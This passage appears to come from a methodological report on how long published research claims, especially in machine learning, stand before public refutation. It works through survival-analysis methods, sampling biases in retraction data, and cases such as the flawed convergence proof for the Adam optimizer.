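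Faulty records can also cause errors in a search. The bibliographic index they used had attached an unrelated abstract to a well-known 2020 paper on how language models improve with size. The model extracted six irrelevant methods from that abstract, and in a first draft of the results these ranked among the most widely used methods.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether AI systems overstate how closely existing papers match a new research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims of a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Dropping the claims they rejected would raise the share of correct claims from about a third to nearly two-thirds, but would also lose three genuine matches. Recognising a similar paper is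 a different task from recognising a contradiction, so the gain might not carry over.

Automatic searches have had some success in mathematics, where problems tend to be stated exactly. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru cite a project in which a language model went through 700 problems listed as open on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. It resolved 13 of them, eight by finding a paper that had already settled the question. The stop date for each of those eight is the date of that earlier paper, but a study that relied on the website would have recorded them as unsettled.

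## Estimating the lag when many claims are still unsettled

Even a thorough search will find no refutation for many claims. If a claim is nine months old and nobody has refuted it, we know only that its lag is longer than nine months. Statisticians call such a record censored. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and the methods they use, known as survival analysis, also work for claims.

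Two obvious shortcuts make lags look too short. Leaving out the unrefuted claims keeps only those refuted quickly enough to fall within the study period. Entering each unrefuted claim's current age as its final lag assumes that all of them were refuted on the last day of the study.

### The survival curve and the hazard

Let T be a claim's age at its first public refutation. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, that is, the share of claims still unrefuted at age t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The median lag is the age at which it reaches 0.5.

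The hazard h(t) is the rate at which critics refute claims of age t, counting only claims that have lasted that long. Suppose 100 claims reach the age of one year unrefuted and critics refute five of them in the next month. The hazard at that age is then about 0.05 per month, however many other claims failed during the first year. Anyone who knows the hazard at every age can work out the survival curve, and the reverse:

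S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

With a constant hazard of 0.05 per month, 55% of claims would still be unrefuted after a year, and the median lag would be about 14 months. A three-year-old claim would also be as likely to be refuted in the next month as a new one. If the hazard falls with age, old claims are safer than new ones. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) shows a falling hazard in 825 women with ovarian cancer, whose risk of death was highest in the first year after diagnosis. Whether the hazard for research claims also falls has to be tested with data, and the answer may differ between fields.

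### The Kaplan–Meier estimate for ten claims

The usual way to estimate a survival curve from censored records is the Kaplan–Meier method. Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the ages at which refutations happened. At each such age tⱼ, let nⱼ be the number of claims still unrefuted and under observation just beforehand (the claims "at risk"), and dⱼ the number refuted. Then

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), multiplying over all tⱼ ≤ t

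Each factor is the share of at-risk claims that remained unsettled past that age. A censored claim counts as at risk until its last observation and then drops out, so the estimate uses everything known about it.

In an invented example of ten claims, critics refuted five, at ages of 2, 4, 4, 7 and 12 months. The other five were unrefuted when last observed, at 3, 6, 9, 15 and 20 months.

| Age in months | Claims at risk | Refuted | Share getting past this age | S(t) |
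|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.675 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.36 |

Eight of the ten claims are at risk at month 4, because one was refuted at month 2 and observation of another ended at month 3. The curve first drops below 0.5 at month 12, so the estimated median lag is 12 months. The median among the five refuted claims is 4 months. Treating all ten ages as final lags would give a median of 6.5 months.

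If a sample has no censored claims, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of claims not yet refuted at each age. Joëts and Mignon (2025) drew such a curve in *Slaying the Undead* for 25,480 retracted research articles, with a median of 640 days from publication to retraction. Their curve had to end at zero because the sample included only retracted articles, so it can't show what share of all articles a journal will ever retract.

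The same ten claims give a rough hazard of 0.061 refutations per claim per month, from five refutations in 82 claim-months of observation. Three refutations came in the 49 claim-months up to month 6, two in the 22 claim-months from month 6 to month 12, and none in the 11 claim-months after that, when only two claims were left. At the average rate, one would expect only about 0.7 refutations in those last 11 claim-months, so their absence is very weak evidence that older claims are less likely to be refuted.

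How far to trust the curve itself depends on the number of claims at risk. A standard approximation for its variance, Greenwood's formula, appears in Iijima, Momozaki and Ando (2026), *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval-Censored Data*:

Var[S(t)] ≈ S(t)² × Σ dⱼ/(nⱼ(nⱼ − dⱼ)), adding over all tⱼ ≤ t

At month 12 the sum is 1/90 + 2/48 + 1/20 + 1/6, or about 0.269. The standard error is 0.36 times the square root of that, which is 0.19. A simple 95% interval runs from just below zero, an impossible value, to 0.73. The last refutation accounts for more than half of the sum because only three claims were at risk when it happened. By the usual method, these ten claims are compatible with any median of 4 months or more. If the claim that failed at month 12 had still been standing when observation ended, the curve would have stopped at 0.54 and there would be no estimated median.

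Medical researchers have often left out the uncertainty in their survival estimates. Altman, De Stavola and colleagues (1995) examined 132 papers for their *Review of survival analyses published in cancer journals*. Many of the studies were small, but only 13 of the 84 that used the most common test to compare survival curves indicated how uncertain the estimates were. Almost half of the 132 papers did not summarise how long patients were followed.

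For claims, the length of follow-up matters at least as much. The median age of the five unrefuted claims at last observation is 9 months, but Clark and colleagues prefer a reversed Kaplan–Meier calculation, which treats the end of observation as the event and refutation as censoring. This gives a longer follow-up, 15 months, because it accounts for the refuted claims, which would have been observed for longer if they had not been refuted.

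### What the Kaplan–Meier method assumes

The calculation assumes that a censored claim is as likely to be settled later as claims of the same age still under observation. This is reasonable when claims are censored only because the study ended, but less so if a coder stops following claims that nobody cites any more. Critics probably attack popular claims more often than forgotten ones, so the claims still being followed would be settled at a higher rate than those that dropped out, and the curve would fall too fast.

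The estimated lag can also be too long. Barrajón and Barrajón (2020), in *Effect of Right Censoring Bias on Survival Analysis*, simulated data sets of a thousand patients with complete follow-up and then removed some of the information. Ending observation at a common date, as an interim analysis does, left the estimated survival curve about right. Ending follow-up early for only some patients made survival look better than it was, and the bias grew with the share of patients lost. The equivalent for claims is losing track of some of them before their refutations appear. Missing a refutation in the search biases the estimate even more, because the coder keeps counting the claim as at risk until the end of the study.

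The method also assumes that a claim published in 2016 faced the same hazard at each age as one published in 2025. Clark and colleagues point out that the longest times in a study tend to come from the people who entered first. If all ten claims had been observed until the same day, the curve beyond month 12 would be based only on claims published at least a year before that day. If critics have since become quicker, that part of the curve reflects conditions that no longer hold. Drawing separate curves for early and late claims would test this, but ten claims are far too few to divide.

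Multiplying the factors together also assumes that the refutations are independent. Claims from the same paper are often confirmed or refuted together, and a batch re-evaluation can refute a dozen claims on the same day with the same method. Greenwood's formula would treat these as a dozen independent refutations and give an interval that is too narrow. A simple remedy is to use one claim per paper. A study that needs all the claims can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole papers or batches, although this doesn't help much if there are only two or three batches.

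### Confirmation as a competing outcome

So far we have treated only refutation as an event, but a claim may be confirmed first. Suppose the claims last observed at months 6 and 9 left the study because independent researchers had confirmed them. Counting them as censored would assume they are as likely to be refuted later as unsettled claims of the same age. This makes little sense, because the evidence that confirmed them also makes later refutation less likely.

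Statisticians call confirmation a competing risk here: an event that prevents the event of interest or changes its probability. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, set out a calculation in two steps. The first is to estimate the share of claims still unsettled at each age, counting both refutation and confirmation as events. The second is to multiply the unsettled share just before each refutation by the proportion of claims at risk that critics refuted at that age, and add up the results:

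F(t) = Σ U(tⱼ₋₁) × dⱼ/nⱼ, adding over all tⱼ ≤ t

Here the tⱼ are the ages at which any claim was settled, U(tⱼ₋₁) is the share still unsettled just before tⱼ, and dⱼ is the number of claims refuted at tⱼ. F(t), the cumulative incidence of refutation, is the estimated share of all claims refuted by age t.

| Age in months | Claims at risk | Event | Unsettled just before | Added to F(t) | F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
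| 2 | 10 | 1 refuted | 1.000 | 1.000 × 1/10 = 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 refuted | 0.900 | 0.900 × 2/8 = 0.225 | 0.325 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 confirmed | 0.675 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 refuted | 0.5625 | 0.5625 × 1/5 = 0.1125 | 0.4375 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 confirmed | 0.450 | 0 | 0.4375 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 refuted | 0.3375 | 0.3375 × 1/3 = 0.1125 | 0.550 |

By month 12, the estimated share refuted is 0.55. The same calculation for confirmations gives 0.675 × 1/6 + 0.45 × 1/4 = 0.225, and the remaining 0.225 are unsettled, so the three shares add up to 1. Counting confirmed claims as censored would overstate the refuted share as 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Calculating the confirmed share the same way and adding the two would soon give totals above 100%.

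The 0.64 has a meaning, but rarely a useful one. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers have read such figures as the probability of the event in an ideal world where the other outcomes do not exist. For claims, that would be a world in which nobody ever confirms anything and the confirmed claims go on being refuted at the same rate as the rest. The second condition assumes that the two outcomes are independent. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that no data can test this, because nobody sees what would have happened to a patient after the competing event. The cumulative incidence does not need this assumption, but it still needs ordinary censoring, such as the end of the study, to be unrelated to a claim's prospects.

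It also describes only the first verdict on each claim. A confirmed claim may later be refuted, whereas a patient's death is final. A study that wants to include such reversals has to keep following confirmed claims and estimate their hazard of refutation separately. Two confirmations among ten claims would provide almost no data for that estimate. Abandonment could be a third outcome, but it seldom has a usable date, so in practice abandoned claims stay among the unsettled ones.

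### Refutations dated only within a range

The Kaplan–Meier method requires the exact age at which each refuted claim was refuted. For some claims, such as Mikolov's 2015 statement about Doc2Vec, the sources give only a range, which statisticians call interval censoring.

Batch re-evaluations can give an exact date for disclosure, but only a latest possible date for detection or for the first time a claim would have failed a test. If nobody had tested the claim before, the true date could be any time between publication and the re-evaluation.

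There are three common ways to handle a claim whose event fell somewhere between ages l and r. One is to use r itself, the age at which somebody found the failure. Another is to use the midpoint, (l + r)/2. The third, Turnbull's method, does not pick a date. It looks for the survival curve that makes the observed ranges most probable, by maximising

∏ [S(lᵢ) − S(rᵢ)], multiplying over all claims i

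Each factor is the probability that a claim's event falls within its range. For an unrefuted claim, r is infinite, so its factor is S(l).

Using the later end of the range makes claims seem to last longer than they did. Iijima and colleagues compared this method with the midpoint and Turnbull's method in simulations with 100 patients and a handful of check-ups, some of them missed. When they estimated the average time without the event within a set window, the later date overstated it by about 9%, while the other two methods were within 1%.

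Midpoints worked well there because the gaps between check-ups were short and fairly regular, but the gaps between tests of a research claim can be years long. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* warns that midpoints can bias a curve, especially at early ages, and can make it look too precise because the analysis treats guessed dates as known. Midpoints can do more harm in comparisons between groups. In one setting simulated in *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring* (2026), again with 100 subjects, the 95% intervals for one effect contained the true value 96.5% of the time when the analysis used the full ranges and 0% of the time when it used midpoints.

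In a small sample, a single uncertain date can change the result. Suppose a batch study supplied the record from month 10 onward for the claim refuted at month 12, and nobody had tested the claim before. The refutation date could then fall anywhere from 0 to 12 months, with a midpoint of 6. Recalculating the curve with the midpoint gives 0.56 at month 6 and 0.42 at month 7, so the estimated median falls from 12 months to 7.

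In *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) followed the main conclusions of 474 articles on hepatitis and cirrhosis published between 1945 and 1999. A panel of liver specialists judged whether each conclusion was still true, obsolete or false. The original analysis treated each failed conclusion as having lasted until the panel met. A critic objected that an old conclusion might have failed decades earlier, which would inflate the estimate, so in the update they estimated the year each one failed. They report that the findings of the first analysis did not change, and the estimated half-life was 45 years. That figure combines false and obsolete conclusions, and it is based on specialists' opinions, so it does not measure the time to a published refutation.

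All three methods assume that the timing of the tests is unrelated to the time of failure. This assumption fails when researchers choose claims for a batch study because the claims already look doubtful, and better calculations can't fix the problem.

### A share of claims that is never refuted

Some claims are true, and no sound evidence will ever refute them. One way to allow for this is to suppose that a share p of claims will never be refuted and that the rest follow an ordinary survival curve S₀(t), which eventually falls to zero:

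S(t) = p + (1 − p)S₀(t)

If p is 0.3 and a tenth of the refutable claims remain unrefuted at 12 months, S(12) is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. As the rest of the refutable claims are refuted, the curve levels off at 0.3. Medical statisticians call this a cure model because the flat part of the curve represents patients whose disease will not return.

For claims, p would include false claims that nobody ever tests as well as true ones. The level part of the curve also might not come from a separate group of claims. *survextrap*, a paper on a software package for extending survival curves, points out that the same curve arises if everyone has the same hazard and that hazard declines towards zero. A field where 30% of claims can never be refuted and a field where critics gradually lose interest in every claim could therefore produce identical data.

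It is also easy to mistake a flat stretch of the curve for a lasting plateau. The curve for the ten invented claims stays at 0.36 from month 12 to month 20, but that stretch is based on only two claims, and the 95% interval reaches down to zero. It is therefore weak evidence that 36% of the claims are safe forever.

A larger sample does not solve the problem. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 patients with a hazard that rose and fell in waves but never disappeared for good, so the true never-affected share was zero. When follow-up ended after two to three units of time, the curves seemed to level off, and a cure model estimated that share at 54% to 56%. Standard tests also indicated that there was a plateau and that follow-up had been long enough. When follow-up ended after six to seven units, the estimate was still about 25%.

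They concede that the hazard looks contrived, but periodic testing of claims could produce a similar pattern. The curve drops when a batch study appears and stays flat until the next one. Putter and Andersen note that medical curves often drop in steps because patients have scans at fixed intervals, and that a long gap between late scans may look like a cure.

Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow-Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, offer a more practical standard. They count follow-up as long enough if, among those who can have the event, the chance of its happening after the study ends is below a small threshold such as 1%. Their test assumes that events do not become more common late in follow-up, and it requires the user to name a time after which an event is almost impossible. Cancer specialists may know enough to choose that time. It is hard to see how someone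 studying research claims would choose it, because a discrepancy in something as widely used as word2vec went undocumented for six years, and a new testing method could lead to many late refutations.

Putter and Andersen prefer to model what happens to the patients who do not have the event. In one example, leukaemia patients over 30 seemed slightly more likely to be cured, but the fuller analysis showed that they were more likely to die before they could relapse. Similarly, claims of one kind may seem unusually unlikely to be refuted because researchers confirm them sooner. Estimating the cumulative incidence of confirmation and of refutation would show this without guessing about the distant future.

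### Comparing kinds of claim with the Cox model

A researcher may want to know whether critics refute claims about defences faster than claims about interpretability, allowing for other differences such as whether the authors released code. The Cox model does this by comparing hazards. Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003) give it in *Survival Analysis Part II* as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ)

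The x terms describe the claim. For instance, x₁ could be 1 for a defence and 0 for an interpretability claim, and x₂ could be 1 if there is public code. The baseline hazard h₀(t) belongs to a claim for which every x is zero. It can have any shape, so the researcher does not have to decide in advance whether the hazard rises or falls with age. (The p in this formula is the number of features, not the never-refuted share.)

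The quantity exp(b₁) is the hazard ratio. If it is 2, then at every age critics refute surviving defences at twice the rate of surviving interpretability claims with the same other features. This need not double the share of defences refuted or halve the time they last, because under the model doubling the hazard squares the survival curve. If the ten-claim curve were the baseline, a kind of claim with a hazard ratio of 2 would have 0.36² = 0.13 still unrefuted at month 12. The share refuted would rise from 0.64 to 0.87, an increase of about a third, and the median would fall from 12 months to 4.

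The model assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same at every age. This can fail even when it holds for each individual claim, as Dumas and Stensrud (2025) explain in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*. Suppose that in each of two fields, half the claims are flimsy and half are sturdy. In the slower field, the monthly hazards are 0.10 for flimsy claims and 0.01 for sturdy ones. In the faster field, both are doubled. At publication, the faster field's overall hazard is twice the slower one's. After a year, the faster field has lost most of its flimsy claims, and the overall hazard for the remaining claims is about 0.039, compared with 0.033 in the slower field, a ratio of only 1.2. Someone looking only at year-old claims might conclude that critics in the two fields work at nearly the same pace.

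*Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (2025) traces this argument to a 2010 commentary by Hernán. According to that commentary, the hazard ratio may even drop below 1 at late ages, making a harmful treatment look protective. Recording how sturdy each claim was at the start would help, but nobody has a reliable measure of that.

The precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on the number of refutations, and unrefuted claims add little. If critics had refuted five claims of each kind, an estimated ratio of 2 would have a 95% interval of very roughly 0.6 to 7, too wide to show which kind fails faster. If they had refuted none of the interpretability claims, the best-fitting ratio would be infinite. Adding features to the model makes infinite estimates more likely. Raff applied the model to the time taken to reproduce papers and had to add a penalty because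 the fit would not converge.

Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing survival curves at chosen ages, which does not require a constant hazard ratio. For claims, this would mean reporting the share of each kind refuted within, say, one year and three years, with intervals. When confirmations are common, those shares should be estimated as cumulative incidences. A Cox model that counts confirmed claims as censored can estimate how quickly critics refute the claims still unsettled, but its hazard ratio alone does not determine which kind of claim ends up refuted more often.

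## How the choice of sample distorts the measured lag

A survival curve needs a sample that includes claims nobody has refuted. Many published figures on how fast science corrects itself come instead from lists of papers that journals have already retracted. These lists underrepresent long lags, especially when the papers are recent or the field is growing quickly.

### Right truncation

A list of refuted claims leaves out any claim refuted after the list was compiled. Statisticians call this right truncation. Unlike a censored sample, a truncated one has no record of claims not yet refuted.

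*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates the problem with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that sample only if they died within 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within five. People who fell ill later would seem to die sooner even if the disease took the same course in everyone.

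Retraction lags are distorted in the same way. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, studied 2,047 retracted articles found in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, in May 2012. The mean time from publication to retraction was 32.91 months overall, 49.82 months for the 714 articles published by the end of 2002, and 23.82 months for the 1,333 published later. The later articles had less time to be retracted before the search, which would shorten their mean lag even if journals had not become faster. An article published in January 2003 could have a lag of at most 112 months, and one published in January 2011 at most 16, while the longest lag in the sample was 304 months.

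A rough calculation suggests that this could explain most of the fall. It assumes that journals kept the same pace throughout, with lags following an exponential distribution (the constant-hazard case) with a mean of 50 months, about the same as in the older group. It also assumes that articles destined for retraction appeared at a steady rate from January 2003 until the search. Those already retracted by the time of the search would then have a mean lag of about 26 months and a standard deviation of about 22. The observed figures were 23.82 and 22.17.

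Truncation alone could therefore have produced nearly all of the fall. That doesn't prove it did, since the older group may be a poor guide to the normal pace. The earliest retraction of an indexed article dates from 1977, and some of the older articles may have waited a long time because journals seldom retracted anything.

Steen and colleagues warned that journals might not yet have recognized all the recent articles that needed retracting, but still concluded that editors were retracting articles significantly faster than in the past. To estimate how many retractions were still to come, they used a curve showing the share of retractable articles that journals retract by each age. They divided the 151 articles from 2010 that journals had already retracted by 0.6841, the share for three years, and got an eventual total of 221. However, the articles from 2010 were on average only 22 months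 old at the time of the search, and the curve gives a share of about half at 20 months. Using the share for 22 months would give a total of nearly 300.

Sorting the same articles by year of retraction reverses the trend. The mean lag was 29.60 months for retractions up to 2002 and 33.81 months for later ones. Steen and colleagues took the increase as a sign that journals were retracting older work than before. A reader who saw only these two figures could conclude that correction had slowed.

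The pattern is even stronger in *Retractions in cancer research*, where the mean lag was almost 24 years for papers published before 1995, 7.3 years for those from 1995 to 2004 and 2.3 years for those from 2005 to 2014. Faster retraction is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the papers in the last group were all far too recent to have had a 24-year lag. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* also found shorter delays in recent years and attributed them to a faster response by the scientific community, but it did not adjust for truncation.

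### Correcting for the observation window

The simplest remedy is to follow articles from every publication year for the same length of time. Wadhwa, Rasendran and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Trends, Characteristics, and Citations of Retracted Articles in Cardiovascular Medicine*, did this with a five-year period in a study of 445 retractions. They still found that journals had retracted newer articles sooner (P = 0.04), so some of the speed-up in cardiology may be real. This method ignores retractions after the fifth year, which were 23% of the retractions in their study, and excludes articles less than five years old.

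Another method keeps all the refuted claims but judges each lag against the longest one that could have been observed. If w is the time from a claim's publication to the end of the study, and t is its lag, the claim contributes

f(t) / F(w)

to the likelihood, the quantity that the analysis maximizes. Here f(t) is the probability density of a lag of t, and F(w) is the probability of a lag no longer than w. Dividing by F(w) means that a short lag counts as little evidence of speed when only a short lag was possible.

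Seaman and colleagues also describe a version that assumes no particular shape for the distribution. It is the Kaplan–Meier method run backwards, starting from the longest lag. In this invented example, the study ends in December 2024 and critics work at the same pace throughout:

| Year of publication | Refuted in the same year | Refuted one year later | Refuted two years later | Mean lag in years |
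|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 10 | 6 | not yet possible | 0.4 |
| 2024 | 10 | not yet possible | not yet possible | 0 |

In the uncorrected data, 30 of the 46 refutations (65%) came in the year of publication, and the mean lag fell to zero in two years. To correct these figures, we start with the 20 claims from 2022, the only ones that could have a two-year lag. Four of them did, so 80% of lags are one year or less. Of the 32 claims from 2022 and 2023 with lags of one year or less, critics refuted 20 (62.5%) in the year of publication. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.625 gives 0.5, so half of the refutations come in the year of publication, 30% a year later and 20% two years later. These proportions match the 2022 row, and the corrected mean lag is 0.7 years.

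The result applies only to claims that critics refute within two years. A truncated sample contains no information about lags longer than its longest window, or about how many claims nobody ever refutes. A researcher can estimate what is missing by assuming a shape for the distribution of lags, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption. Seaman and colleagues tried this with 304 people who had died of COVID-19 early in the British epidemic. The mean time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days in the sample. One family of curves gave corrected means of 19 to 36 days, depending on the method of fitting. Across all their models, the estimated share of eventual deaths that took more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%, compared with 2% in the sample.

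### Growth of the literature

Suppose we work out the age of every claim refuted this month. If the field is growing, there are many more one-year-old claims than ten-year-old ones, so most of the refutations will concern young claims even if critics are equally likely to refute a claim at any age.

Let the number of new claims grow at a continuous rate g per year. For every claim published now, there were e^(−gt) claims published t years ago. If lags are exponential with rate r, the true mean lag is 1/r. The number of refutations now with a lag of t is then proportional to

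e^(−gt) × r e^(−rt) = r e^(−(r + g)t)

This is the shape of an exponential distribution with rate r + g, so the refutations have a mean lag of 1/(r + g).

Machine learning has grown fast enough for this effect to be large. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) reports that submissions to the ICLR conference rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. That gives a growth rate g of ln(19,619/1,013)/8, or about 0.37 a year. If the true mean lag were three years, the refutations would have a mean lag of 1/(0.33 + 0.37), or about 1.4 years.

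Biomedicine has grown much more slowly. According to Steen and colleagues, the number of articles indexed in PubMed rose from 281,100 in 1973 to 1,051,000 in 2011, a g of about 0.035. At that rate, a true mean of three years would be measured as 2.7 years. Someone comparing refutations in the two fields would conclude that claims are refuted almost twice as fast in machine learning, even though the whole difference came from growth. The formula also works for a shrinking field, where g is negative. If the number of new papers on a topic fell by 18% a year (a g of −0.2), a true mean of three years would be measured as 7.5 years.

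Growth can hide a real slowdown too. If the number of critics didn't keep up with the number of papers, claims would go untested for longer. But with g at 0.37, doubling the true mean lag from three years to six would raise the apparent mean only from 1.4 years to 1.9.

Submissions to one conference are only a rough stand-in for the number of claims, and their growth has not been steady. ICLR (2026) counted 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026, an increase of 68%. Hiemstra (2026) put 2027 submissions at 60,000 and shared a post in which the researcher Denny Zhou wrote that this was more than in all previous years combined. A recent jump like this mainly adds refutations with very short lags, and it cannot be put straight into the formula, which assumes that growth has been constant for several times the mean lag.

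Reversing the formula to recover the true mean is therefore risky. With an apparent mean of 1.42 years, an estimate of 0.3 for g gives a true mean of 2.5 years, while an estimate of 0.5 gives 4.9 years.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they trace infections back to their source. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (2018) explains that, while an outbreak is growing, measuring backwards from the newly infected gives too much weight to short intervals. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, recommend grouping cases by the earlier event and correcting for truncation. They warn against correcting for both truncation and growth, because this can make the delay look too long.

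This is because the two corrections largely deal with the same missing cases. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* points out that exponential growth makes truncation worse because a larger share of cases began shortly before the cut-off. Comparing each lag with its own window already accounts for this. If the number of claims in the table above had doubled every year, the backward calculation would still have given 50%, 30% and 20%.

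### Unequal scrutiny

Even a complete set of refutations with perfectly corrected dates would show only the errors that somebody looked for. Imagine two fields in which 40% of claims are false. Researchers test each claim at a rate of 0.5 a year in the busy field and 0.05 a year in the quiet one, and every test of a false claim exposes it. The share of all claims refuted by age t is

0.4 × (1 − e^(−st))

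where s is the rate of testing. For 1,000 claims in each field, the expected results after two years are:

| | Busy field | Quiet field |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 632 | 95 |
| Claims refuted | 253 | 38 |
| Claims that passed | 379 | 57 |
| Share of all claims refuted | 25% | 4% |
| Share of tested claims refuted | 40% | 40% |
| Mean lag of the refuted claims | 10 months | 12 months |

Someone who saw only the refutations might conclude that the quiet field was six times as reliable, and comparing the lags would not correct this impression. A false claim lasts two years on average in the busy field and twenty in the quiet one, but the mean lag among refuted claims is nearly the same in both fields because none of those claims could have taken more than two years to refute. To see that the fields are equally error-prone, one also needs the records of passed tests.

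This makes one finding by Steen and colleagues hard to interpret. They used a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles, as a stand-in for scrutiny. Impact factor explained only about 1% of the variation in time to retraction among articles retracted for misconduct, and they concluded that scrutiny was not a major factor. But their sample contained no flawed articles that had escaped retraction, so they could not test whether scrutiny affects the chance of being caught. The problem is less severe than in the invented fields because their observation period was much longer than two years, though two-thirds of their articles came from the last decade.

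Differences between fields are just as ambiguous. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation* found that journals had retracted 2.1 of every 10,000 papers in molecular biology and genetics, but only 0.17 of every 10,000 in computer science. The higher rate could reflect more errors, more checking or a greater willingness to retract. Retracted papers also had a median of eight citations, compared with one for all papers, so they are not typical of the literature.

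Critics don't choose which claims to test at random either. Suppose that researchers in the quiet field were good at spotting doubtful claims and tested true claims only half as often as false ones. They would refute 57% of the claims they tested within two years, though only 40% of all claims were false. Recording the tests that claims pass corrects for how much testing goes on, but not for how critics choose which claims to test.

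### Following claims forward from publication

A sound sample starts with a list of everything published in some period, such as all the papers a conference accepted in one year. The researcher draws claims from the list at random, without knowing what became of them. To avoid waiting ten years for results, the researcher can use an old list, as long as later citations and controversies play no part in the draw. However, some of the early criticism on social media may have disappeared by then.

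The researcher then follows every claim to the same age or to the end of the study, keeping the unrefuted ones as censored records. The researcher must also search equally thoroughly for critiques of each claim. Well-known papers already get more scrutiny in the literature, and searching harder for objections to them would increase that imbalance.

Each record should list every test of the claim, including those it passed, with the test's date, design and result. Analysts can then estimate how often claims are tested and, separately, how often they fail. The count of passed tests will usually be too low, because someone who tries to break a method and can't may publish nothing. One way around this is to commission tests of a random subset of claims, so that which claims are tested no longer depends on critics' interests. Bianchi and colleagues did something similar when they ran one automated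 checker on 2,500 randomly chosen papers, although it could find only errors visible in the papers themselves.

The main obstacle to using a random sample is the size it needs. At the rate for computer science, a random sample of 100,000 papers would contain about two retractions, so a study of this kind has to measure the time to public refutation instead. Even then, 500 claims from the quiet field would yield only about 19 refutations in two years and about 79 in ten.

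## How long errors stood in general machine learning papers

Errors in well-known machine learning papers have stood for periods ranging from less than a year to about six years before someone publicly refuted or qualified the claim. The cases below were chosen because they are known, so they show a range and not an average. Two of the claims appeared in *Nature* and another won a conference prize. Few papers get that much attention, and a similar error in an obscure paper might never be found.

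The main source for several cases is the position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, who wrote some of the critiques themselves. They give only years, so many of the lags in the table are ranges. Where a year comes from a conference or journal, there may also have been an earlier preprint, which would make the lag longer.

| What was wrong | Claim | First public | Refuted or qualified | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
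| Mathematics | The Adam optimizer converges on convex problems | 22 December 2014 | 27 October 2017 to 29 January 2018 | 2 years 10 months to 3 years 1 month |
| Mathematics | An exact formula describes best-of-n sampling | 2020 | January 2024 | 3 to 4 years |
| Comparison | New deep reinforcement learning methods beat older ones | various years | August 2021 | up to 6 years |
| Comparison | The Sophia optimizer beats its rival | May 2023 | June 2024 | 13 months |
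| Comparison and mathematics | Condensing a data set protects privacy | 2022 | 2022 | under 1 year |
| Built-in assumption | Brain-like representations emerge from a navigation task | 2018 | 2022 | 3 to 5 years |
| Built-in assumption | Generative models will collapse when trained on model output | 2023 | 2024 | under 2 years |
| Interpretation | Large language models gain abilities suddenly | 2022 | 2023 | under 2 years |

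The table leaves out a dispute over a prize-winning 2023 optimization paper. A critic said the paper's main contribution was eight years old, which would make the paper unoriginal but not false.

### The convergence proof for Adam

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) proposed an optimizer that gives each of a model's weights its own step size. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients (the slopes of the error with respect to that weight) and another, v, of their squares. It then divides the step by the square root of v. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how far back the two averages reach.

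Kingma and Ba also claimed to prove that Adam converges on convex problems, those whose error surface has no misleading dips. In each round t, the optimizer picks a point xₜ and then learns the error function fₜ. Its regret after T rounds is the difference between its total error and that of the best fixed point in hindsight:

R(T) = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

The claim was that the average regret, R(T)/T, shrinks to zero.

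Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found a false step in the convergence proof for Adam. Kingma and Ba had assumed that the effective step size, after dividing by √v, never grows. This holds for ordinary gradient descent with shrinking steps, but it can fail for Adam because v falls after a run of small gradients.

Reddi and colleagues then built an example in which Adam goes to the worst possible point. In it, x lies between −1 and 1, and the slope of the error is 3 in one round and −1 in each of the next two, repeating forever. The slopes in each cycle add up to 1, so the best fixed point is −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, once v has settled into its cycle, the steep round moves x about 1.05 step sizes towards −1, and the two shallow rounds move it back by 0.76 and 0.97. Adam drifts 0.68 step sizes the wrong way in every cycle and ends up at 1, because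 dividing by √v shrinks the large, informative slope to almost the size of the small ones.

This example uses unusual settings, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed β₁ below √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails. The commonly recommended values, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, meet this condition.

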